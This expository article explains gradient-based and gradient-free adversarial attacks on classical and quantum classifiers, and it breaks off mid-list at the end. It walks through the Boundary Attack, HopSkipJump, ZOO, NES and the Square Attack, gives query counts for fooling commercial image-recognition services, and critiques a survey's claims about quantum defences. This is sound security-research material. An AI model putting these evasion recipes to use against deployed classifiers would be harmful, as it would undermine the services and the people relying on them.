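# Gradient-free attacks on classical and quantum classifiers, and the quantum-specific defences proposed in response

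## Gradient-free attacks, quantum classifiers and the claim that links them

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier changes its label from "dog" to "cat". Most methods for finding such a change follow the model's gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. In a gradient-free attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and uses only its outputs to find the change.

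Small changes to the input can also fool quantum classifiers, which run some or all of the classification on a quantum computer. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) reviews simulations and an experiment on superconducting hardware that showed this. In response, researchers have proposed defences based on quantum effects, including hardware noise, random encodings of the data and quantum error correction. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives gradient-free attacks as a reason for this work. Whether that reason holds depends on whether each defence removes something a gradient-free attacker needs.

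### How a gradient leads to an adversarial example

Suppose a classifier sorts images of 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the products to get a score, then assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Half the weights are +0.1, half are −0.1, and one image scores 0.4. An attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the 100 changes together lower it by 0.5. The score falls to −0.1 and the classifier assigns the image to class B, although each pixel has changed by only a twentieth of its range.

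The image changed class because of the direction in which the attacker changed each pixel. If the attacker had chosen "darker" or "brighter" by tossing a coin for each pixel, most of the contributions would have cancelled, the score would typically have moved by about 0.05, and the image would have stayed in class A. West and colleagues show the same contrast in a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The network withstands random changes as large as the deliberate ones that defeat it.

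The 0.05 is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The example uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. Other studies use the ℓ₂ norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and budgets in the two norms cannot be compared directly.

In this toy model the attacker can read the right direction off the weights. In a neural network the direction differs from image to image, and the attacker has to compute it. Write ℓ(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with true label y. Training holds the data fixed and changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it, and the gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the slope of the loss in every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size:

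x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Here ε is the budget, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. FGSM produces the change described above when applied to the 100-pixel classifier with ε = 0.05.

A single step works well when the loss is close to a straight slope. When the loss curves, the direction that was right at the starting image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each:

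xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The projection Π brings the image back inside the budget after each step. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks in their basic form, meaning the attacker knows the model's parameters and can differentiate through the model.

### What an attacker can do without the gradient

A company that sells access to a model over the internet does not release the model's parameters. Its customers, including any attacker, can only submit inputs and read outputs, which makes the setting black-box. The difficulty of an attack depends on what the outputs contain.

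Some services return class probabilities, and an attack that uses them is score-based. Suppose that the 100-pixel classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, so that the score of 0.4 becomes 59.87% for class A. The attacker brightens one pixel by 0.05 and asks again. If the answer is 59.75%, the weight of that pixel is negative. One query for the original image and one for each pixel, 101 in all, recover every sign that FGSM would have used. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, gives the general formula, in which eᵢ changes only pixel i and δ is a small step:

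slope in pixel i ≈ [ℓ(x + δeᵢ) − ℓ(x)] / δ

An attack of this sort estimates a gradient, but researchers call it gradient-free because the attacker is never given one. Practical versions, such as the zeroth-order optimisation attack (ZOO), use queries more efficiently.

If the service returns only the predicted label, the one-pixel method gives the attacker no information, because all 101 queries return "class A". A decision-based attack instead starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original image, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a version for quantum classifiers that uses random steps.

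In a third approach, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with FGSM or PGD, and submits the result to the target. For a quantum target, Razavi-Far and colleagues describe querying it on a set of inputs, recording the labels, training a classical network to reproduce them, and running PGD on that network. Such transfer attacks succeed because an adversarial example for one network often fools another. West and colleagues report a conjecture that this happens because separately trained networks learn the same informative but fragile features of the data. Transfer attacks use the substitute's gradients, which a defender cannot disrupt by changing the target's gradients.

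Real attackers may also have partial knowledge of a model, which places them between the white-box and black-box settings. *Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) treats these grey-box attacks as a separate category. Razavi-Far and colleagues give the example of an insider at a quantum cloud provider who knows how the victim's circuit loads its data but not how it classifies them, which is a problem for any defence that depends on keeping the encoding secret.

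### Gradient masking and adversarial training

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without moving its decision boundary, the border between regions assigned to different classes, away from the data. If the owner of the 100-pixel classifier replaces the smooth probability with a bare 1 for class A and 0 for class B, the output becomes flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But the boundary has not moved, so the altered image with the score of −0.1 still falls in class B, and an attacker with labels or a substitute model can find it. Masking can also happen by accident, for instance when a defender adds randomness for another purpose and makes the gradients too noisy to use. Attackers broke a series of classical defences of this type in 2018, and Razavi-Far and colleagues accordingly call masking an incomplete defence,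 which is even weaker against black-box attacks.

Adversarial training tries to move the boundary itself. During training, an inner loop attacks the current model and an outer loop adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the attacked inputs correctly:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), the maximum running over all δ within the budget

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic model, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD or a similar attack. West and colleagues point out that the method therefore offers no guarantee, and that a model that withstands the kind of attack used to produce its training examples may not withstand a different kind. Razavi-Far and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an undefended model.

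### A quantum classifier step by step

The quantum model that most attack studies use is the variational quantum classifier, a quantum circuit with adjustable settings. It takes an ordinary list of numbers as input and outputs a class label. *Predominant Aspects on Security for Quantum Machine Learning* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2024) explains the components for newcomers, and a single-qubit circuit is enough to show how they fit together.

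A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the original state, so no instrument can read α and β from a single qubit. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ such numbers.

The classifier first encodes the data as a quantum state. In angle encoding, each feature sets the angle by which a gate rotates one qubit. A feature x turns a qubit that starts in |0⟩ into cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩. Amplitude encoding instead writes the features into the 2ⁿ amplitudes of the joint state of n qubits, so 8 qubits can hold a 256-pixel image. However, preparing an arbitrary state of this kind takes a circuit whose length grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

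The trainable gates come next. Some rotate single qubits by angles θ, which an ordinary computer adjusts during training, like the weights of a neural network. Others entangle two qubits, so that the pair's state can no longer be written as a separate state for each qubit. The circuit repeats this pattern in layers. West and colleagues simulated a circuit with 10 qubits, 200 layers and roughly 10,000 gates.

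The last step is the measurement. An outcome of 0 counts as +1 and an outcome of 1 as −1. The average over infinitely many runs is the expectation value E, and its sign can serve as the class. For one qubit with one feature x and one trainable rotation θ about the same axis, E = cos(x + θ). If x = 1.2 and θ = 0.3, then E = cos(1.5) ≈ 0.07, which means class A. Raising x to 1.3 gives E = cos(1.6) ≈ −0.03, which means class B, so the changed input is a simple adversarial example.

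A real device can only perform a finite number of runs. Each run with its single measurement is called a shot, and the average over S shots differs from E by about √((1 − E²)/S). This statistical error is called shot noise. With 100 shots it is about 0.1, larger than the 0.07 that separates the clean input from the boundary, so the device would mislabel the clean input about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 shots the error falls to 0.01.

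### What a gradient costs on quantum hardware

The usual way to differentiate a neural network, backpropagation, reuses intermediate values from inside the computation. A simulator of a quantum circuit can do the same, because it keeps the whole state in memory. A quantum computer cannot, because a measurement halfway through destroys the state. Experimenters use the parameter-shift rule instead, which Li and Deng (2021), in *Recent advances for quantum classifiers*, describe as widely used for training. For a standard rotation gate with angle θ it gives

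∂E/∂θ = ½ [E(θ + π/2) − E(θ − π/2)]

The rule is to run the circuit once with the angle increased by a quarter turn and once with it decreased by a quarter turn, then subtract the second value of E from the first and halve the result. This is exact despite the large shifts, because E depends on each such angle as a sine wave plus a constant. In the one-qubit example, the rule gives −sin(1.5) ≈ −0.997, the true derivative of cos(x + θ). Razavi-Far and colleagues print the formula with the loss in place of E. Strictly, the formula applies to the expectation value E, and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss.

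Under angle encoding, the features are also rotation angles, so an attacker can apply the parameter-shift rule to them. The rule requires two expectation values per feature, each estimated from S shots. If each of d features is used in one gate, the gradient takes 2dS runs of the circuit. With 256 features and 1,000 shots, a single FGSM step takes 512,000 runs, and 20 steps of PGD take more than 10 million. A non-linear loss adds one more expectation value, that of the unshifted circuit. If the circuit loads each feature several times, the number of runs rises in proportion. Amplitude encoding needs another method because a feature is not the angle of any single gate.

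Each of those 2d expectation values comes from querying the classifier at a changed input. A black-box attacker who can shift each feature by a quarter turn, and who receives the expectation value or a score from which to compute it, can therefore compute the gradient without knowing anything about the trainable gates. The service has to accept inputs that far from normal data, and shot noise makes the gradient estimate less accurate. Even so, white-box access helps an attacker less on quantum hardware than on a classical network, where backpropagation returns the whole gradient in one pass.

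Quantum gradients can also vanish. Li and Deng describe barren plateaus, regions where the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, leaving the training landscape flat except near the best settings. This seriously hinders training, but a defender can try to use it against attackers, who would then need exponentially many shots to determine the gradient's direction.

### Changing the input and changing the state

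An attack on a quantum classifier can change either the classical input or the quantum state. An attacker who uses the model through a cloud service changes the classical input x, with the size of the change limited by a norm such as ℓ∞. An attacker who controls the quantum state, because the data are quantum or because they can interfere after the encoding, changes the state ρ to some ρ′, usually within a limit on the trace distance between the two. The trace distance is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. The probability of any measurement outcome can differ between the two states by at most this distance.

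There is no fixed conversion rate between the two budgets. Raising the feature in the one-qubit example by 0.1 moves the state by a trace distance of 0.05. If 100 qubits each encode one feature this way and every feature changes by 0.1, the trace distance is about 0.47. A defence that holds for trace distances up to 0.1 would therefore cover only the first case, even though each feature changes by the same amount in both.

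Much of the worry about quantum classifiers comes from a theorem about random quantum states. According to West and colleagues, Liu and Wittek showed in 2020 that for a state drawn at random from all possible states of n qubits, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ. In so many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that splits the space in half. Encoded photographs are not random states, though, and for a common form of angle encoding West and colleagues cite a much slower decline, as 1/√n. The theorem shows that adding qubits can make a classifier more vulnerable, but not how vulnerable any particular classifier is on real data.

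### The claim and its two sources

Razavi-Far and colleagues open their chapter on defences by stating that the study of evolving threats, including gradient-free attacks, "has directed research toward quantum-specific protection mechanisms". For this claim they cite the review by West and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and a 2025 article by Kejriwal, Goel and Sharma.

West and colleagues never use the term "gradient-free". They cite ZOO once, in a group of typical classical attacks that an earlier study had tried on a quantum classifier, without singling it out. They give three other reasons for interest in quantum defences. First, quantum hardware produces noise and random outcomes anyway, so a defender may as well use them. Second, no measurement can perfectly distinguish two overlapping quantum states, which limits how differently a classifier can treat an input and a slightly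 altered copy. Third, a quantum model might learn features that classical models cannot, so that adversarial examples built on a classical substitute fail against it. This would guard against transfer attacks, which don't need access to the target but do use gradients.

West and colleagues come closest to the survey's claim when they remark that classical defences kept failing against improved attacks. Some of those attacks used only queries, so a generous reader could find the claim in that remark. But they conclude from the failures that researchers should look for certificates, which are proofs that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance. Certificates also exist for classical models.

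The second source, *Advancing adversarial robustness in cybersecurity*, covers gradient-free attacks, but its subtitle describes the defences as "quantum-inspired", which suggests that they are not quantum-specific. A quantum-inspired defence borrows mathematics from quantum theory and runs on a classical computer, usually to protect a classical model, whereas a quantum-specific defence relies on a physical quantum effect. The success of a quantum-inspired defence is therefore no reason to build one out of qubits. Razavi-Far and colleagues make the same distinction earlier in their survey, where they cite this article as an example of quantum-inspired work and then exclude that field from their scope.

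Razavi-Far and colleagues' own overview of the literature also fits poorly with the claim. If gradient-free attacks had steered the field, one would expect researchers to test quantum classifiers against them routinely. The survey lists eight studies as evasion attacks (attacks on the inputs of a finished model). Seven of them assume white-box access, and only three include a black-box setting, a label that also covers transfer attacks. The survey also states that query-based attacks have received less attention than white-box ones.

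There is little evidence, then, that gradient-free attacks led people to propose quantum-specific defences. Such attacks could still be a good reason to want these defences, but only if the defences work against an attacker who doesn't use gradients. The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. They write that noise, random encodings and error correction tend to smooth out or remove the sharp gradients on which attackers rely, in some cases by correcting the perturbation outright. Correcting a perturbation would stop any attacker, however they found it, but smoothing away gradients may stop only attackers who use them.

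## Finding an adversarial example from a model's answers alone

An attacker learns little from a label until the image is close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can change the label. Each label then shows which side of the boundary the changed image is on. Label-only attacks therefore first move the image close to the boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this works on large image classifiers, using a method called the Boundary Attack.

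### The Boundary Attack step by step

The attack starts from an input that the model already labels differently from the original, even if the two look nothing alike. If any wrong label will do, the attacker generates images with random pixels until the model gives one a different label from the original's. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, they start from a real image of that class. For example, to make a model label a photograph of a cat "Dalmatian", the attacker starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually makes it look more like the cat.

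Each round has a sideways move and an inward move. For the sideways move, the attacker adds random noise whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original, then rescales the result to restore that distance. If the model still returns a wrong label, the attacker moves the image towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance and queries again. If either move would restore the correct label, the attacker discards it and draws new noise, so the distance to the original never increases.

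The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways moves from a point on it stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably within a single step, and the attack shortens δ; if half or more do, it lengthens δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often the inward moves succeed. As the image approaches the nearest point of the boundary, only tiny inward moves succeed, so ε shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

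On the 100-pixel classifier with weights of ±0.1, the boundary is flat and the image with a score of 0.4 lies at an ℓ₂ distance of 0.4 from it. The Boundary Attack would end close to that distance without estimating a gradient, and it would change each pixel by about 0.04 in the direction that FGSM would have chosen from the gradient.

### Distances and query counts

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box attacks: FGSM; DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower gradient method that searches for very small changes. For each adversarial image, they divided the squared ℓ₂ distance from the original by the number of pixel values. They took the median over 1,000 images for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and over 250 images for ImageNet, a set of larger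 photographs in 1,000 classes.

On MNIST the Boundary Attack scored 0.0036, a typical change of 6% of the brightness range per pixel. Carlini–Wagner scored 0.0022, DeepFool 0.0043 and FGSM 0.042. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, again between DeepFool (0.75 × 10⁻⁷) and Carlini–Wagner (2.2 × 10⁻⁷). When the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong label, the Boundary Attack scored worse than Carlini–Wagner on every network tested, by 10% on CIFAR-10 and by about 70% on an ImageNet network. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two distinct adversarial examples, at similar distances from the original.

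Hiding everything except the label hardly protected these models from an attacker who could make enough queries. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradients, Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions and no gradients. Those counts are for running each attack to convergence, but an attacker who only needs the change to be invisible can stop much earlier. In the Dalmatian example, the image looked like an ordinary cat after about 10,000 queries.

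Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first one. The second network's probabilities then saturate so strongly that its gradients vanish. FGSM failed completely against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its score on MNIST was 0.0042 for the distilled network and 0.0036 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the score from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Brendel and colleagues call the distances fairly similar, which is accurate for MNIST but slightly understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where the change had to be about one and a half times as long.

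They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which sells image recognition online, using only the name that the service returned for each picture. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. A few of the changes to the pictures were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were far larger, typically 3 to 10% of the brightness range per pixel. Some left slightly noticeable noise. The evidence for these attacks is more limited because the paper shows only five examples for each model.

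### HopSkipJump: a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards any sideways move that restores the correct label, along with the information that this direction leads back across the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate the boundary's orientation.

A round of HopSkipJump begins with a binary search along the line between the original image and a misclassified one. The attacker queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the line where the label changes, and repeats. For a 28 × 28 image and the ℓ₂ norm, the recommended precision is 784⁻¹·⁵, or one part in 21,952, which takes fifteen halvings to reach.

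From that point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, takes a short step of length δ along each, and records the answer as φ = +1 if the model misclassifies the result and φ = −1 if it doesn't. The estimated direction is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Directions that lead deeper into the misclassified region count positively and the others count negatively. Their components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel, leaving a vector that points away from the boundary. Because the binary search stops slightly on the misclassified side, the answers are more often +1 than −1, and Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer from each φ to reduce the resulting error. They prove that the expected estimate approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks, if the model's score varies smoothly.

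The attacker then takes a step along v. In round t, the attacker first tries a step length equal to the current distance divided by √t, then halves it until the model misclassifies the result. The next binary search moves the image back towards the original. B starts at 100 and grows with √t.

A hundred labels give only a rough estimate of the direction. For a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about 0.27, where 1 is perfect and a random guess would give about 0.03. In the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 colour image, it falls to about 0.02. This is one reason larger images take more queries.

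Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks at fixed query budgets. The table gives the median ℓ₂ distance when any wrong label counts as a success, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data and model | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
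| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were closer to the original images after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's were after 20,000. The reduction in queries was larger in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to get about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original in every pixel, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. On MNIST, HopSkipJump got close to the original sooner, but its advantage had nearly disappeared by 20,000 queries. Forcing a chosen label still took many queries. On ImageNet, the median distance for that task was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

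Reducing the number of queries this much makes an attack more practical. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours and 1,000 queries take 33 seconds. An attack that needs fewer queries is also harder to detect, because a service can watch for long runs of nearly identical inputs.

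Later work has further reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without finding the exact distance to the boundary along either. It tests both at a single distance and keeps the direction whose label changes. The median of the distribution of boundary distances is a good choice for this test distance. The paper reports that ADBA beat four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

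### When the model also returns scores

An attacker who receives class probabilities can measure slopes anywhere and has no need to find the boundary first. The zeroth-order optimisation attack (ZOO) does this one pixel at a time. It uses a symmetric version of the one-pixel difference, increasing pixel i by δ in one query and decreasing it by δ in another:

slope in pixel i ≈ [ℓ(x + δeᵢ) − ℓ(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

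Querying on both sides cancels the error from the curvature of the loss but doubles the number of queries. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so one full gradient takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take 31,360. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a single gradient takes 301,056. ZOO avoids most of these queries by estimating the slopes for a small batch of pixels and changing those pixels before moving on to another batch.

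Two other methods change all the pixels together. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draws n random directions uᵢ from a normal distribution and estimates the gradient as

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ℓ(x + σuᵢ) − ℓ(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ · uᵢ

where σ is a small step. Each bracket measures how fast the loss rises along one direction, and the sum weights the directions accordingly. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses the same formula with directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker chooses n, so an estimate can cost 100 queries instead of 1,568, but it is correspondingly noisy. With 50 directions in 784 dimensions, and therefore 100 queries, its cosine with the true gradient is about 0.25 when the loss is a straight slope.

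HopSkipJump's 100 labels gave 0.27 under similarly ideal conditions. Once the attacker is at the boundary, a label can therefore be about as useful per query as a score. Scores mainly let the attacker skip the search for a misclassified starting point and the return to the boundary in every round. A defender who rounds off or withholds the probabilities forces the attacker to take these extra steps but gains little other protection.

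The Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square patch of the image, shifts each colour in the patch up or down by the full budget ε, and keeps the change if the loss goes up. The patches get smaller as the attack proceeds. Because the attack only compares losses, a flat or misleading slope at the original image affects it much less than it affects ZOO or NES. All of these methods rely on repeatable answers, and randomness in the model makes small differences between scores harder to measure.

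### The price of a gradient on quantum hardware

White-box attackers have a large advantage on classical networks, where DeepFool used 37 gradients and an attack relying only on the model's answers used 1.2 million queries. But on quantum hardware, computing each gradient with the parameter-shift rule takes far more work, and *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) argues that no other method avoids this. Any unbiased estimate takes a number of measurements proportional to the number of input features, whereas a classical gradient takes at most about five times as much computation as a prediction.

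If ResNet-50 were a quantum model and each gradient took two evaluations per input value, DeepFool's 37 gradients would take about 11 million evaluations, roughly nine times the number of queries the Boundary Attack makes. The comparison is crude because each evaluation takes many shots, and estimating a slope precisely takes a different number of shots from determining a label reliably. If it is even roughly right, a defence that makes quantum gradients harder to compute would obstruct a method that attackers already have reason to avoid.

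### The survey's quantum boundary attack

Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a "quantum boundary attack" that perturbs quantum states. The attacker starts with a state ρ and a perturbation large enough to change the classifier's label. In each round, the attacker adds a random step to the perturbation and keeps the result if the label is still wrong and the perturbation is shorter. Otherwise, the attacker shrinks the step size by a fixed factor and tries again.

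This resembles the Boundary Attack, but it has no step toward the original input, and its step size can shrink but never grow. Without the inward step, the perturbation gets shorter only when a random step happens to point the right way. At least half of all random steps lengthen the perturbation, so at least half of the rounds will typically shrink the step. If each reduction multiplies the step by 0.9, then after 200 rounds the step is usually below a ten-thousandth of its original size, and the search has effectively stopped, however large the perturbation still is. The description also omits the rule that keeps the perturbed state physically valid, which is needed because a quantum state plus an arbitrary random vector is generally not a quantum state.

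The survey states that the attack converges in O(√d) queries, where d is the dimension of the Hilbert space containing the quantum states. For n qubits, d is 2ⁿ, so ten qubits give d = 1,024 and √d = 32, which would be very few queries. The survey offers no derivation. For the attack itself, it cites Brendel and colleagues and two papers on quantum classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022) and *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020). Brendel and colleagues do not support the claim, since they give no rate in terms of dimension and their experiments are on classical images.

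The claim also conflicts with simple geometry. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the current perturbation, with a typical overlap of 1/√d. A step can therefore shorten the perturbation only if it is at most about 1/√d as long, and such a step removes about 1/d of the perturbation's length. Even if every step left the label wrong and the attacker always used the best step size, halving the perturbation would take about 3.4d queries. For ten qubits that is roughly 3,500 queries, compared with 32 at the √d rate. The √d rate could be right only for some weaker meaning of "converges", and the survey doesn't define the word.

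For most attackers, the Hilbert-space dimension is the wrong measure of the search space, because someone who submits classical data through a cloud service searches over the input's features. With angle encoding, 50 features occupy 50 qubits, whose Hilbert space has about 10¹⁵ dimensions, but the attacker has only 50 numbers to change. Amplitude encoding is the exception, because the number of features roughly equals the dimension.

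An attacker who can alter the states directly has a larger space to search, but a defender can remove part of it. Liao and colleagues propose a way to do this for encodings that prepare each qubit separately. The classifier measures copies of every qubit to determine its state, then substitutes the closest state that the encoding could have produced. This would undo changes that correspond to no classical input, whether or not the attacker used gradients to find them, but it would not stop an attacker who changes the classical input itself.

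### Query attacks on two simulated quantum classifiers

Experimenters have run gradient-free attacks on quantum classifiers, including a genetic algorithm against a trapped-ion processor. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) ran HopSkipJump and the Square Attack on two quantum models in simulation. The models classify each row of measurements from an electricity grid as natural or the result of a cyberattack. Islam and Shihavuddin compressed 128 measurements into 8 features and gave each feature a qubit.

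The two quantum models were a variational quantum classifier and a quantum-kernel support vector machine. The latter encodes inputs as quantum states, measures the similarity of two inputs by the overlap of their states, and classifies a new input by its similarity to stored training examples. Six classical models served as comparisons. The perturbation budget was measured in the ℓ∞ norm, in units of each feature's standard deviation σ in the training data.

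With about 600 queries per row, HopSkipJump overestimated the quantum kernel's robustness. The median distance to the adversarial examples it found was 3.41σ for the quantum kernel, compared with 0.48σ for the variational classifier and 0.01σ to 0.88σ for the classical models. But random noise of 0.5σ changed 45% of the quantum kernel's predictions, more than for any other model tested. For 28 of the 67 rows that the kernel had labelled "attack", the noise changed the label in at least two of three tries. Each of those 28 rows therefore has an adversarial example at 0.5σ, but for 22 to 27 of them, the closest one HopSkipJump found was farther away.

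The distances also depended heavily on the attack's starting point, which the software library picks at random. Over ten restarts, the kernel's median distance ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ, so a single run could have led to very different conclusions. Islam and Shihavuddin then repeated the attack with larger query budgets and five new restarts for each budget.

| Median distance found, in σ | About 600 queries | About 2,800 | About 10,900 |
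|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel, all 100 rows | 2.70 | 1.71 | 0.42 |
| Quantum kernel, 67 rows labelled "attack" | 6.45 | 5.18 | 4.08 |
| Neural network, all 100 rows | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), all 100 rows | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

At the largest budget, the quantum kernel's overall median dropped below the neural network's, erasing its apparent advantage. The error on the "attack" rows remained, with 18 to 22 of the 28 still placed beyond 0.5σ. Islam and Shihavuddin suspect the binary search, which may settle on a distant crossing and miss a nearer one if the line between the original and the starting point crosses the boundary several times. The quantum kernel's prediction changed more than once along 26% of random lines within 0.5σ, compared with 17% for a similar classical kernel. They did not count crossings along the attack's own, longer paths, so the explanation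 is plausible but unproven. Some LightGBM rows showed the same contradiction, so the problem is probably not specific to quantum models.

Attacks that used the model's scores showed that the quantum kernel was vulnerable. Islam and Shihavuddin measured performance by macro-F1, an average over the two classes that is about 0.50 for random guessing on these data and 0 when every label is wrong. With about 600 queries per row and changes of at most 0.5σ, the Square Attack lowered the quantum kernel's macro-F1 from 0.563 to 0.007. A white-box attack using gradients from the simulator lowered it to 0.013, but adversarial examples transferred from a neural network lowered it only to 0.499. Someone who had tried only the transfer attack and the low-query version of HopSkipJump could therefore have wrongly reported that the quantum classifier was robust. Score-based attacks with about the same number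 of queries also cut the macro-F1 of the three classical tree models to between 0.09 and 0.20, although those models have no gradients. The Square Attack did the most damage to two of them, and an attack based on evolution strategies did the most to the third.

These detectors were poor even before the attack. The variational classifier scored 0.476, slightly worse than guessing, so its fall to 0.018 is weak evidence about the robustness of quantum models in general. The quantum kernel had a fairer test on two simulated power grids, where it scored at least 0.988 on clean data. The Square Attack, limited to changes of 0.1σ, lowered every accurate model's score there to between 0.28 and 0.33, and the quantum kernel scored lowest on both grids. Random noise of the same size left the models' scores between 0.35 and 0.91. However, the attacked quantum circuits ran in exact simulation, so each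 query returned a noise-free answer that a real quantum processor could only approximate with many shots.

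## Why hiding gradients failed: the defences of 2018

A defence that only hides a network's gradients should not be expected to protect it, since score-based attacks fooled decision trees, which have no gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

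### A classifier whose gradient is zero

Consider a classifier with a single feature. Let m be the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and let the classifier report

P(class A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−km))

where k sets how steeply the probability changes at the boundary. Its slope is k · P · (1 − P). With k = 1 and m = 0.3, P is 0.574 and the slope is 0.245. With k = 1,000, the factor 1 − P is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. Neural networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores P as exactly 1 and the slope as exactly 0. FGSM therefore leaves the input where it is.

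The label still flips at the same place. An attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary by binary search, as in HopSkipJump, along a segment of length 1 from the input into class B. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024, whether k is 1 or 1,000.

A score-based attack can have more trouble here than a label-based one. If the service returns the rounded probability, every small change gets the answer 1, so a method such as SPSA also estimates a slope of zero. The attacker has to try steps long enough to cross the boundary. A white-box attacker can solve this more easily by differentiating the raw score km instead of the probability.

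That solution worked against defensive distillation. Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but attackers restored it to almost 100% by using the raw scores.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's raw scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. An attack using the standard cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the raw scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

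### The nine ICLR defences

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds:

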